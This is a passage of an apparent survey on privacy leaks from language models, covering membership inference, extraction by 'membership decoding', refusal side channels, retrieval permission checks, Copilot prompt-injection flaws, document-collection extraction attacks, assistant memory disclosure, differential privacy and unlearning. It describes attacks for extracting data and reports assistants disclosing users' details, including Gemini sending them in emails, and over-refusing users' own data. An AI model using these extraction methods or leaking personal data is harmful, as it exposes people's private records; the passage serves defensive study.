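Hallinan and colleagues used a simpler text-only attack. They gave a model the start of a document, collected several continuations, and measured how many runs of words these shared with the rest of the actual document. On WikiMIA, the AUC for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models was at most 0.64. GPT-4o was more resistant, but the test cannot show whether refusal training, other chat training or different data caused this. The researchers acknowledge WikiMIA's problem with dates and note that there are few alternatives for models whose training data is secret.

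A chatbot is unlikely to refuse to continue a Wikipedia article, but it might well refuse to continue a patient's file, which would make a text-only attack harder. Refusal would not stop someone who has downloaded the model and can read its probabilities directly.

### Using membership to extract data

An attacker may be able to tell that a record was in the training data even when nobody can extract it. Hayes and colleagues tested whether the model would reproduce the training records among the 1,000 highest-scoring records. Even the easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

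Membership inference can nevertheless help an attacker extract records that a model almost reproduces. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, call their method membership decoding. A model may have memorized most of a passage but rank a more common token just above the correct one, as Pythia 12B did with the 37th token of the passage described earlier. Instead of always taking the most probable token, the method looks for a token that the target model finds much more probable than a smaller reference model does. With the paper's usual setting, its ranking is equivalent to

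score = P / (0.75R + 0.25)

where P is the token's probability in the target model and R is its probability in the reference model. Suppose the next digit of a phone number is 7. The target model gives 6 a probability of 0.40 and 7 a probability of 0.35, while the reference model gives them 0.40 and 0.05. The scores are about 0.73 for 6 and 1.22 for 7, so the method picks the correct digit.

Chen and Shokri gave Pythia models more than 100 tokens of a training passage and tried to recover the next ten. Membership decoding recovered all ten in about 5 to 9 percent of cases where ordinary decoding got one token wrong, and in less than 1 percent of cases where ordinary decoding got two wrong. Membership decoding also failed on roughly one in seven of the sequences that ordinary decoding got right, so an attacker would want to use both.

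These gains are small, and the test data was not personal. The attack uses the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which some commercial services provide. It is weaker when a service returns fewer, and if the service returns only the top token, the attacker has no alternative tokens to choose from.

### When a refusal reveals that a record exists

Protections can also reveal whether a record was in the training data. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, studied output filters that block any text matching the training data. If a system with a perfect filter produces a passage, that passage was not in the data. If the system fails to produce a passage that the prompt makes very easy to copy, the filter probably blocked it because it was in the data.

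The researchers tried this on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with such a filter, using code added to a popular project on different dates. Copilot could produce all the tested code added after October 2021, which suggests that its training data was collected up to then.

In a second experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues simulated a filter for GPT-Neo models and added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter's list. The attack recovered about 90 percent of the keys, using roughly 340,000 requests on average. Because the models had never trained on these keys, everything the attack recovered came from the filter. Differential privacy limits how far an attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate, but they point out that applying it in training does not cover a filter built from the same data.

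They did not test trained refusals or lists of blocked names, but similar reasoning applies. Suppose the clinic's chatbot replies "I can't discuss that patient" about some people and "I don't know anyone by that name" about everyone else. Each refusal confirms that the person named is a patient. A blocked name in a public chatbot is more ambiguous, because the company may have added it after a complaint about false statements. The block still singles the person out, and the French data protection regulator has warned about blocklists for a similar reason.

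Repeated questions can reveal the difference even when a single reply does not. If the chatbot refused 99 percent of questions about patients and 90 percent of questions about other people, one refusal would reveal almost nothing. But 50 refusals in a row would be about 117 times as likely for a patient (1.1^50), assuming the attempts are independent. Raising the refusal rate for patients alone would make this signal stronger. To remove it, the chatbot would have to respond the same way, and refuse equally often, whether or not the person is a patient.

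## Leaks from retrieved documents and stored memories

A chatbot can also leak the documents and notes that the surrounding software supplies along with the user's question. The model receives this text in plain form, so it can leak the text by repeating it. But the software can withhold the text from the model, which is impossible for information already in the weights.

### From question to answer

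Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, describe how a standard retrieval system works. Software first converts every document in a collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, compares it with the documents and selects the closest matches:

R(q, D) = the k documents in collection D most similar to question q

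The software then gives these documents to the model with the question and the company's instructions, P. If F is the model, the answer is

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

The search selects documents by relevance alone, and neither formula depends on who is asking. A permission check can restrict the search to Dᵤ, the documents in D that user u may read, so that the model never receives a document the user could not open.

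The software can also search everything, then remove the documents the user may not read before passing the rest to the model. This protects the text equally well, but if the search returns only the five best matches and the user may not read any of them, the model receives nothing, even if the sixth would have answered the question. An output filter can check the finished answer, but by then the model has already used the restricted document.

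Wherever the check happens, it has to use the permissions of the person asking. If the assistant searches with an account of its own that can open every file, any employee can have the assistant fetch files they couldn't open themselves. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Tran and colleagues cite the example of 2024 research in which Microsoft's workplace assistant exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

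### The salary file

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant, "Is my pay fair for my job?" The company's files include its pay policy, the employee's contract and a spreadsheet of everyone's salaries. The spreadsheet closely matches the question, so the assistant's search returns it.

The company could instruct the model not to reveal other people's pay. The chance of a leak is then

Pr[leak] = Pr[file reaches the model] × Pr[answer reveals a salary | file reaches the model]

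If the spreadsheet reaches the model in 80 percent of conversations about pay, and the model reveals a salary in 1 percent of those, a salary leaks in about 8 of every 1,000 conversations about pay. Better refusals reduce the 1 percent rate, but an employee who keeps rewording the question may increase it.

The model might also reveal a salary without stating it. Suppose one answer gives the average salary of a five-person team as £50,000, and a later answer gives the average for the four people other than the manager as £45,000. The manager must earn 5 × £50,000 − 4 × £45,000 = £70,000. Neither answer contains anyone's salary, so a model that considers each question separately may answer both.

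If the search instead covers only files the employee may open, the first factor is zero. No prompt can make the model reveal salaries from a spreadsheet it has not received. The model can still answer from the pay policy and the contract, which is more useful to the employee than a refusal. Lee and Lee's test with trade documents showed the same contrast between instructing a model and restricting its data.

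This protection depends on the check working properly, the permissions being correct, and no copy of the salaries being stored somewhere the employee can open, such as in an old email attachment. If someone in human resources saved the spreadsheet in a folder open to the whole company, the check would let it through. The model's refusal would still be useful, but it would be the only protection left.

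### What failed in workplace assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents, can expose files whose permissions are too broad. According to *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), Microsoft says Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view. But companies often open sites to all their staff, create public links or leave old group memberships unchecked, so many employees can read files that nobody meant them to see. Microsoft calls this one of the most common risks for companies that adopt Copilot.

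Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that the company had seen many cases of AI agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Zenity sells tools that monitor such agents, so it has an interest in the problem, and the article does not say how many cases there were. Still, Bargury's explanation is convincing. Finding a misplaced salary file used to take hours, which deterred most people, but an assistant can find it in seconds, even for an employee who was not looking for it.

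A different control failed in February 2026. Companies can set a rule that stops Copilot from using emails labeled confidential, but John reports that a code error let Copilot Chat summarize such emails if they were in the user's own Sent Items or Drafts folder. According to TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails*, Microsoft said the error gave nobody access to information they were not already authorized to see. By that account, the permission check still worked. Rules outside the model can evidently have faults too, but engineers can correct faulty code, and Microsoft was distributing a fix by February 10.

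Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the rule working. The writer asked Copilot about "Project Bunny", an invented project mentioned in a labeled email. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the label. Like the clinic chatbot's refusals, this reply confirms that a record exists, but it does no harm here because the user already has the email.

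Permission checks also do little against an outsider who takes control of an assistant working for an authorized user. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw that let attackers steal emails and authentication codes through specially written links. The flaw combined weaknesses in web security with prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that the assistant treats as instructions. The user was entitled to read those emails, but the system failed by letting an outsider direct the assistant and receive the results. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) reports three more flaws, which researchers disclosed in December 2026. Attackers could exploit these through an unread email, although the researchers know of no affected customers. Microsoft has fixed all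 four flaws.

### Extracting a whole collection

A permission check cannot distinguish between users who may all search the same documents, such as the customers of a public help service. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tested four other defenses against six attacks in this situation, using collections of medical questions, Enron emails, *Harry Potter* text and Pokémon descriptions.

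To extract a document collection, an attacker has to make the search return new documents and get the model to reproduce them. In five of the attacks, the attacker explicitly asked the model to copy the documents. In the other, the attacker asked natural-looking questions about the subject and gathered information from the answers.

| Defense | What it does | Where it helped | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
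| Block on suspicious questions | A language model rejects questions that seem intended to extract documents | Blocked most questions that asked for copies | Missed the natural-looking questions |
| Similarity threshold | The search drops documents that match the question poorly | Nearly eliminated retrieval at strict settings | Strict settings also dropped documents that ordinary users needed |
| Instruction to withhold | The prompt tells the model not to reveal raw or private text | Reduced leakage in most attacks | Natural-looking questions seldom triggered it |
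| Instruction to summarize | The prompt tells the model to give only a brief summary | Reduced copying in all six attacks | A summary can still contain a private fact |

The researchers measured how much of a collection an attack reached by dividing the number of different documents it retrieved by the total number of results, including repeats. If 100 questions return five documents each, and 150 of those 500 results are different documents, the score is 30 percent. The highest-scoring attack on an undefended system used software to construct unnatural questions that led to unexplored parts of the collection. Its score fell from 60.9 percent to 24.0 percent when the system used a similarity threshold.

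For the natural-looking questions, the score rose from 24.5 to 31.3 percent. The threshold removes poor matches from the total, so the score can rise without the attacker finding more different documents. The result still shows that such questions get past a moderate threshold, because they resemble what an ordinary user would ask.

The model mostly paraphrased the documents when answering the natural-looking questions. In a further test on Vietnamese medical records, its answers to these questions scored only about 2 out of 100 for matching the documents' wording, compared with about 99 or 100 for two attacks that asked for copies. This is a major drawback for an attacker who wants the exact text, such as that of a novel, but it protects patients less because a paraphrase can reveal a diagnosis just as well as the original sentence.

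The researchers also told four models to copy documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced more than two small open models did, which the researchers attribute to the OpenAI models following instructions better. A more capable model may therefore leak more from its documents unless its training also makes it better at recognizing what to withhold.

The researchers also tested using software to rewrite the documents before the system indexed them, so that the search could not retrieve the originals. This protected the text better than either instruction to the model, though the answers still resembled the original documents in meaning. They tested it only on the *Harry Potter* and Pokémon collections because of the expense. They estimated that rewriting 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,097 and take more than ten days. A large company could easily afford the cost, but the delay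 might be a problem for a collection that changes every day.

Qi and colleagues conclude that no single defense gives complete protection. For a public help service, the safest approach is to leave private records out of the collection.

An attacker can also use a retrieval system for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular document is in the system's collection. In one method that Tran and colleagues describe, the attacker hides some of the document's words and asks the assistant to fill them in. Correct answers suggest that the document is in the collection. Because some words are easy to guess, a later method compares the answers with those of a reference system.

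### What a security proof covers

*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) proposes a design that gives each user a private, encrypted collection of documents. It encrypts the embeddings as well as the text, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from its embedding. When a user asks a question, the system checks the user's identity, decrypts that user's documents and searches them together with a public collection. Anyone who fails the check can search only the public documents.

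The proof of confidentiality considers an attacker who can read everything in storage but does not have the keys. Suppose this attacker chooses two texts, and the system encrypts one of them. If the encryption method itself is secure, the attacker can do no better than guess which text it was, apart from a negligible advantage:

Pr[correct guess] ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε becomes negligible as the keys get longer. This is a real guarantee, and it would protect the documents if someone stole a copy of the database.

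The proof assumes that secure hardware protects the keys and any decrypted data while the system is running. It does not limit what the model writes after it receives a decrypted document. It therefore offers no protection against someone who uses a stolen login, or against an email in the user's own collection that contains hidden instructions. It also cannot correct a mistake about who should have access. If the company put the salary spreadsheet in the public collection, every employee could search the spreadsheet even though the system was working as designed.

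Zhou and colleagues tested the design against ten kinds of leakage attack on four collections, and every attack failed. Attackers who failed the identity check could search only public documents, which makes this result less surprising. Without encryption, the same check would presumably still have stopped the attacks that relied on asking questions, but not those that tried to reconstruct text from embeddings.

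Each collection in the design is either private to one user or open to everyone, so there is no obvious place for a payroll file that six people in human resources share. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that strict separation can conflict with systems that need to compare data across users. A company would still have to decide who may read each shared file, and the proof does not establish whether those decisions are right.

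### What assistants remember about users

Stored memories work much like a document collection, except that the product builds the collection from the user's conversations. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika using two invented people with 83 personal details each. They mentioned the details in ordinary conversations, such as requests for help with an email, and later tried to get the products to disclose them.

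A response counted as a "safe response" if the product withheld the detail but offered some guidance or asked for clarification. ChatGPT gave safe responses 47.4 percent of the time, Claude 44.4 percent and Replika 16.6 percent. A response that gave neither the detail nor any help counted as a "denial of service". Responses that gave privacy, safety or the product's own rules as the reason were separately marked as "policy refusals". Gemini gave these most often, at 27.5 percent.

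Refusal rates were 31.3 percent for identifiers and 4.8 percent for preferences, a gap that appears to come from these policy refusals. Products may identify a passport number as private more readily than they do a sensitive preference. The low rate for preferences matters more than it might seem, because the category included sexual preferences as well as favorite foods and hobbies.

A product may give a safe response because it has not stored the information requested. In one set of tests, ChatGPT had stored 80.7 percent of the details and Claude 31.3 percent, so their similar rates of safe responses could have different causes. The share of requests that produced no disclosure, with or without help, rose from 69.5 percent with all memory on to 85.8 percent after the researchers deleted everything. They warn against reading this as more refusals, because deletion left less to disclose.

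The researchers also asked for these details while using the invented person's own account. A real user would be entitled to them, so a refusal protects the user only if someone else has gained access to the account, and otherwise keeps people from seeing their own information.

Whether a product disclosed a detail also depended on the kind of request. When the researchers asked Copilot directly for one person's date of birth, it replied that it did not have it, but it disclosed the date in response to a different kind of request. Across the products, responses disclosed health information 14 percent of the time for tasks that required a personal detail and 10 percent of the time for direct questions. A test that only asks "Do you remember my diagnosis?" could therefore miss a disclosure made when the user asks for help writing a letter.

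The researchers tested deletion by first removing the chat history and then the stored memories as well, waiting 48 hours before asking again. The table shows the share of direct questions that produced the correct detail. The comparison excludes Replika.

| Product | Chat history deleted | Chat history and memories deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
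| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Deleting the memories worked well for Gemini and Claude but made almost no difference for Copilot. In a second experiment, though, where the conversations included pasted text with words such as "remember", deletion cut Copilot's rate from 33.3 to 1.9 percent. Tests with two invented people cannot establish why deletion seems to work in some cases and not others.

Pasted text also affected what the products stored. Claude kept none of the identifiers from the ordinary conversations, but it kept half of them when the pasted text contained such cues. Someone who pastes an old email into a chatbot for a summary may unintentionally create a lasting record of its contents.

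An assistant can also disclose memories to other people. When the researchers had Gemini send emails, it disclosed the tested detail to the recipient in 31.9 percent of attempts, even though nobody had mentioned that detail in the conversation. Over repeated attempts, Gemini disclosed 59 of the 83 details at least once, including a home address and a miscarriage. A permission check could prevent this by blocking the email tool from accessing health memories unless the user approves. Jarin and colleagues recommend such controls, with stricter rules for more sensitive memories.

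### Is memorization getting too much attention?

Mireshghallah and Li argue that privacy researchers concentrate too much on memorization. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4 percent covered leaks of training data, and 43.6 percent covered direct leaks of people's chats and other data. Much of the work on direct leaks concerned private or decentralized computing. Only 2.0 percent of the papers covered leaks through agents and the documents or tools they use.

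Mireshghallah and Li think the risk of models repeating pretraining data exactly is overstated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times, but they consider memorization during fine-tuning a real danger. The failures in workplace assistants support their view that other leaks deserve more research. But the number of papers on a subject is a poor measure of the harm it causes, and some problems need more research because they are harder to solve. DeepSeek-V3.1's recall of real Enron addresses is also a reason not to dismiss the risk from pretraining data.

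Their argument is strongest for personal traits that a model can deduce from ordinary text. Suppose someone posts anonymously about a delayed tram, a nearby stadium and the year they left school. A model may be able to work out their city and approximate age, although the post states neither. Models can also infer a location from a photograph that seems to have no identifying details. Access control cannot withhold a city that no document mentions, and removing the post from the training data would not help if someone pastes it into a chatbot.

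AI search tools create a related risk by gathering scattered facts. In one example from Mireshghallah and Li, ChatGPT's deep research feature found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Websites sometimes ask for a pet's name when someone has forgotten a password, so the name could help a thief take over an account. Because the information was already public, a model's refusal to compile it is one of the few protections available. Models are less likely to refuse requests that look harmless, as questions about a cat usually do.

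## Measures that remove data or limit what can leak

Access control can keep a document from a model, but it cannot remove a phone number already stored in the weights. To protect data that a model could learn in training, developers can leave it out, limit how much the model learns from any one record, try to remove a record afterwards, or block it in the finished answer. These measures provide very different guarantees, and the strongest ones make the model less useful.

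### Leaving data out and removing duplicates

Deleting records before training is the surest protection available for the records a developer finds. A model cannot memorize a record it never trained on, so the protection holds whatever an attacker later does with the weights. However, the model may still guess the deleted details correctly, and the deletion can cause it to memorize other people's details.

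Finding the records is the hard part. Software can search for text in the format of an email address or a phone number. It is much less likely to flag "the only dentist in the village, who left her husband last spring", which contains no name or number but identifies her to her neighbors. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies for the view that simple anonymization offers too little protection. Even a detector that finds 99 percent of 10 million phone numbers misses 100,000 of them.

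Removing duplicates is easier, since the software does not have to identify what is private. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* describes a 2022 experiment in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data with repeated passages and near-copies removed. Another experiment from that year found that memorization rises faster than the number of copies, so removing the extra copies of a heavily repeated passage reduces memorization by a larger proportion than it reduces the number of copies.

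In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how repeating contact details in training data affects whether a model reproduces them. They fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. Then they gave the models the text that had preceded each detail and checked whether the detail appeared in the output. In a follow-up that used the same 50 details at every level of repetition, Gemma 2 2B reproduced none of them after one copy, 36 percent after five and 90 percent after ten.

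With ten copies, Llama 3.2 1B produced 64.4 percent of the details and Gemma 3 1B produced almost none, although it reached 61.7 percent with 50 copies. A company therefore cannot rely on a test of another model to decide how many copies are safe.

Removing duplicates also leaves repeated facts in the data if they are worded differently. A customer's phone number may appear in 50 differently worded emails, which the software will treat as 50 different documents. The earlier experiment with synthetic biographies showed that rewording a fact does not prevent a model from memorizing it.

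### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training, so a developer can use it without knowing which records are sensitive. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, give the standard definition. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

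Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. The "result" is the whole trained model, so the limit also applies to anything someone later does with it. No one can weaken this guarantee by prompting the model cleverly, stealing its weights or training it further on other data, whereas refusal training offers no comparable guarantee.

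Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a model's developer did or did not use a certain person's record. With δ = 0, whatever the observer learns from the model can be at most e^ε times as likely if the developer used the record as if not. *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* explains this as a limit on how far evidence can shift someone's odds. Even odds can become at most e^ε to 1, so

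confidence that the record was used ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This comes to 73 percent at ε = 1 and 88 percent at ε = 2. An observer who starts at 1 percent, like the employer checking which of its workers are patients of an HIV clinic, can reach at most about 7 percent at ε = 2. The blog "Ted is writing things" points out that the protection holds even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset.

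At ε = 5, an attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the training data can become 99.3 percent sure. Extracting the record's contents is harder than detecting its presence. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026), the limit on extraction depends on how easily an attacker could have guessed the secret without the model. Someone guessing a random ten-digit phone number has one chance in ten billion. If the number appeared in one record, then at ε = 5 and δ = 0 the model can raise this to at most 148 in ten billion. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, which a guess gets right half the time, the limit is 99.7 percent, so an ε that protects a phone number very well can leave a diagnosis almost unprotected.

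To get this guarantee, developers change the way the model learns from each record. In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient for each record, which is a list of the changes to the weights that would lower the loss on that record. It averages the gradients for a batch of records and adjusts the weights accordingly. Differentially private training scales down any gradient larger than a fixed limit, so that no record can have an unusually strong effect, and then adds random noise to hide whether any particular record contributed. In symbols, the gradient becomes

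g = (1/B) · (Σ cᵢgᵢ + σ · N(0, I))

where B is the number of records in the batch, gᵢ is the gradient for record i, cᵢ is the factor that scales it down, N(0, I) is random noise that follows a bell curve, and σ is the strength of the noise. The software adds up the privacy cost of every training step to obtain the final ε and δ.

The noise is essential. Noor and colleagues also trained models with the limit on gradients but no noise. For Llama 3.2 1B, the limit alone cut extraction after training on 20 copies from 94.7 to 38.7 percent, but after 50 copies the model produced every detail. For Gemma 3 1B, extraction after 50 copies rose from 61.7 to 83.3 percent.

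Larger batches help because more records share the same amount of noise, but they require a great deal of computing. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) reported an early test in which differential privacy stopped small language models from memorizing a planted secret. The most accurate private model had a loss about 10 percent higher than an ordinary model's and took 10 to 100 times as long to train.

### What counts as one record

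A developer using differential privacy has to decide what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and several short documents can share one.

The protection weakens if the same phone number appears in several sequences, because each extra copy can multiply the permitted ratio by another e^ε. The table applies the limit from Che and colleagues to a random ten-digit number at VaultGemma's ε of 2, ignoring δ.

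| Sequences containing the number | Highest chance of extraction the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 in 10 billion |
| 7 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 11 | 36% |
| 12 | 91% |

These are upper limits, and a real model may leak far less. But an attacker who already knows the three-digit area code has only ten million numbers to choose from, and for that attacker the limit reaches 88 percent after eight copies.

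Sinha and McKenna explain the unit of protection similarly in *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's announcement of the model. If a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally provide it. They add that where each record clearly belongs to one user, it would be better to protect all of that user's data as a unit. A company that fine-tunes on support tickets could do this by treating all of a customer's tickets as one record, but it would still have to consider tickets in which other customers mention that person.

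Developers can also duplicate training documents themselves. According to the model's technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), Google gave some sources more weight than others, so a document could enter the training data up to seven times. Each repeat counts as a separate record under the model's privacy guarantee.

### VaultGemma and its re-examination

Google pretrained VaultGemma entirely with differential privacy, using the same 13 trillion tokens as its ordinary Gemma 2 27B model. The guarantee for each sequence is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. δ must be this small because the dataset is so large. The definition of differential privacy alone would permit a training method that reveals each sequence in full with probability δ. The 13 trillion tokens make about 13 billion sequences, so such a method would reveal about one sequence on average. Training with noise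 is not known to fail in this way.

The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of a recent Google model and a model from 2019, both trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

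Sinha and McKenna describe the model as about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The large drop on trivia makes sense because many of the answers are facts that appear in few places. But Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training method, so the table does not isolate the effect of privacy protection on performance.

To test for memorization, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. They detected no memorization, even when they allowed small differences, but every ordinary Gemma model had a detectable rate of memorization. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about personal data, because the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), whose method they followed, found no personal information even in the text that the ordinary Gemma 3 models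 had memorized.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi argued in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026) that a random sample misses the passages a model is most likely to memorize. Most passages appear only once or a few times, and models seldom memorize those even without differential privacy. The researchers instead selected 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public training dataset. Each passage also begins with words that are always followed by the same text in the Pile.

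VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of these passages exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7 percent for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, its rate rose to 9.8 percent. In one case, it completed the second half of a long computer-generated code, which it could not plausibly have guessed. Differential privacy seems to have reduced memorization of repeated text by about 30 percent in this test.

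This does not break the guarantee, which offers little protection for text that appears in many sequences. The size of the reduction is uncertain. Google has not released the training data, so the researchers could not check how many copies of each passage it contained. Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers also did not test comparable passages that the model had never seen, so some of the 7.6 percent may be text the model could predict without having seen it.

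Diwan and colleagues' test for personal data is much weaker. They sent VaultGemma 200 requests such as "Email address of Mark is" and found details of real people in two of the answers, including a council employee in London. But their six templates and ten names make at most 60 different prompts, and they always took the model's most probable answer, so many of the 200 answers must have been repeats. They acknowledge that the two cases do not show memorization.

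Google's result is more relevant to someone whose phone number appears on a single web page, and the re-examination is more relevant to someone whose details appear on many pages.

VaultGemma appears to be the largest released model pretrained with differential privacy, but it is far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots. According to *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), the largest models trained with differential privacy in January 2025 had only hundreds of millions of parameters. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) says Google has since used differential privacy to fine-tune models with several billion parameters, but VaultGemma is the only pretrained model it names. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still presents VaultGemma as the proof that the method works at production scale.

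### Fine-tuning with differential privacy

A hospital or a bank is more likely to use differential privacy in fine-tuning, which involves much less data. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned their four models with differential privacy at ε = 5, they extracted none of the contact details in 9,600 tests, even details that appeared in 50 records. Ten random attempts at each detail also failed. This result is better than the formal guarantee, which provides no useful limit for a detail repeated that often.

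The loss of quality was large. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, Llama 3.2 1B was 47.4 percent accurate, down from 80.7 percent with training that only limited the gradients. VaultGemma fell from 63.9 to 32.4 percent, about the level of random guessing. Models that learn so little might not leak much anyway. Gemma 2 2B is the most persuasive case because it still reached 73.8 percent, down from 86.3.

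Differential privacy can also make a model less truthful. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that did not exist when the model was pretrained. When it wrote about these subjects, an automated checker judged 37.7 percent of its claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9 percent, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about them. The private models stated false things about what they had failed to learn instead of leaving it out. They learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the data, which protects a private phone number but also prevents a medical model from learning about a rare side effect.

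Ustaomeroglu and colleagues likewise found that differential privacy reduced memorization to the level of an untrained model only after most of the benefit of fine-tuning was gone. They propose a method called TRAP, which builds their measure of memorization into training. While the main model trains on half of the data, TRAP penalizes it for assigning any token a much higher probability than a model trained on the other half does. On student essays and medical cases, TRAP removed most of the memorization with little loss of quality.

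TRAP has no formal guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. The final model also learns from only half the data. TRAP may still be a sensible choice for a company that finds differential privacy impractical and would otherwise use no protection.

A privacy guarantee for one stage of training does not cover the others. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling a model "private" because its fine-tuning was private can create a false sense of security, since the model may already have memorized personal data in pretraining. Private pretraining does not protect fine-tuning data either. VaultGemma was pretrained with differential privacy, but when Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without differential privacy, it produced 45.8 percent of the details that appeared 50 times.

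### Unlearning

A company may have to delete someone's record after it has trained a model. The most reliable method is to train a new model from scratch without the record. This is very expensive for a large model, so researchers have developed cheaper methods, called unlearning, that change the existing model. They judge these methods by how closely the result resembles the model that retraining would have produced.

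To remove a record completely with less retraining, a company can divide the training data among several smaller models and combine their answers. It then has to retrain only the model that used the deleted record. But each model learns from less data, which can make the answers worse.

Some developers train a model to say it does not know, which is refusal training with different wording. In a simple test, this can look better than retraining the model without the data. In the earlier example, refusal training cut disclosure of the true address to 0.6 percent, but the rate was 60 percent without the refusal. Suppose a model retrained without the address would still guess it 2 percent of the time. It would do worse than the refusing model in the simple test, but it has no refusal for an attacker to remove.

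Other methods try to change what the model has stored. A common one reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted text, and also trains on other text to preserve the model's general abilities. This can make the address itself less probable, rather than just training the model to give another reply. But it may suppress only the wording used in the unlearning data, and it can damage knowledge the company wanted to keep.

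Che and colleagues note that approximate unlearning of this kind has no formal guarantee for large language models. They cite research in which models that had passed unlearning tests reproduced the "forgotten" text word for word after light fine-tuning on loosely related public material. However, the fine-tuning in *Sleeping Secrets* recovered almost nothing after unlearning. Whether unlearning lasts seems to depend on the method and on what happens to the model afterwards.

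Checking whether unlearning has worked is also hard. Many audits measure the model's loss on the deleted text and treat a high loss as evidence of removal. Che and colleagues built a model that passed such audits but reproduced a planted text word for word in response to one particular prompt. Someone who controlled the training had to hide the text deliberately, and the effect disappeared when the model also trained on the text in the ordinary way. The result is therefore mainly a warning about dishonest suppliers.

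The fine-tuning experiment by Noor and colleagues shows a similar problem without any deception. They tested whether standard privacy scores could predict which memorized contact details a model would produce. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a score based on loss reached 0.69, and a newer membership inference score reached only 0.54. An auditor who wants to know whether the model can still produce a phone number therefore has to try to extract it.

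An unlearning method can also overcorrect. If it makes the true address much less probable than the 2 percent expected after retraining, the difference may reveal that the address was in the training data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that an attacker can look for these unusually low probabilities. A good audit therefore compares the model with one trained without the record or, if training one costs too much, uses smaller models or similar records that the developer left out of training.

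### Output filters

The simplest output filter compares each answer with a list of protected text, such as the training data, and blocks exact matches above a certain length. It works well against long copies.

Ippolito and colleagues argued in 2022 that preventing exact copies can give a false sense of privacy, because a model can reproduce memorized text with small changes that an exact match does not catch. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, they counted an output as a near copy if only a few edits would turn it into the original. A model could therefore pass every exact-match check and still disclose most of a private letter. Che and colleagues likewise describe filters that block exact copies as masking memorization without removing it.

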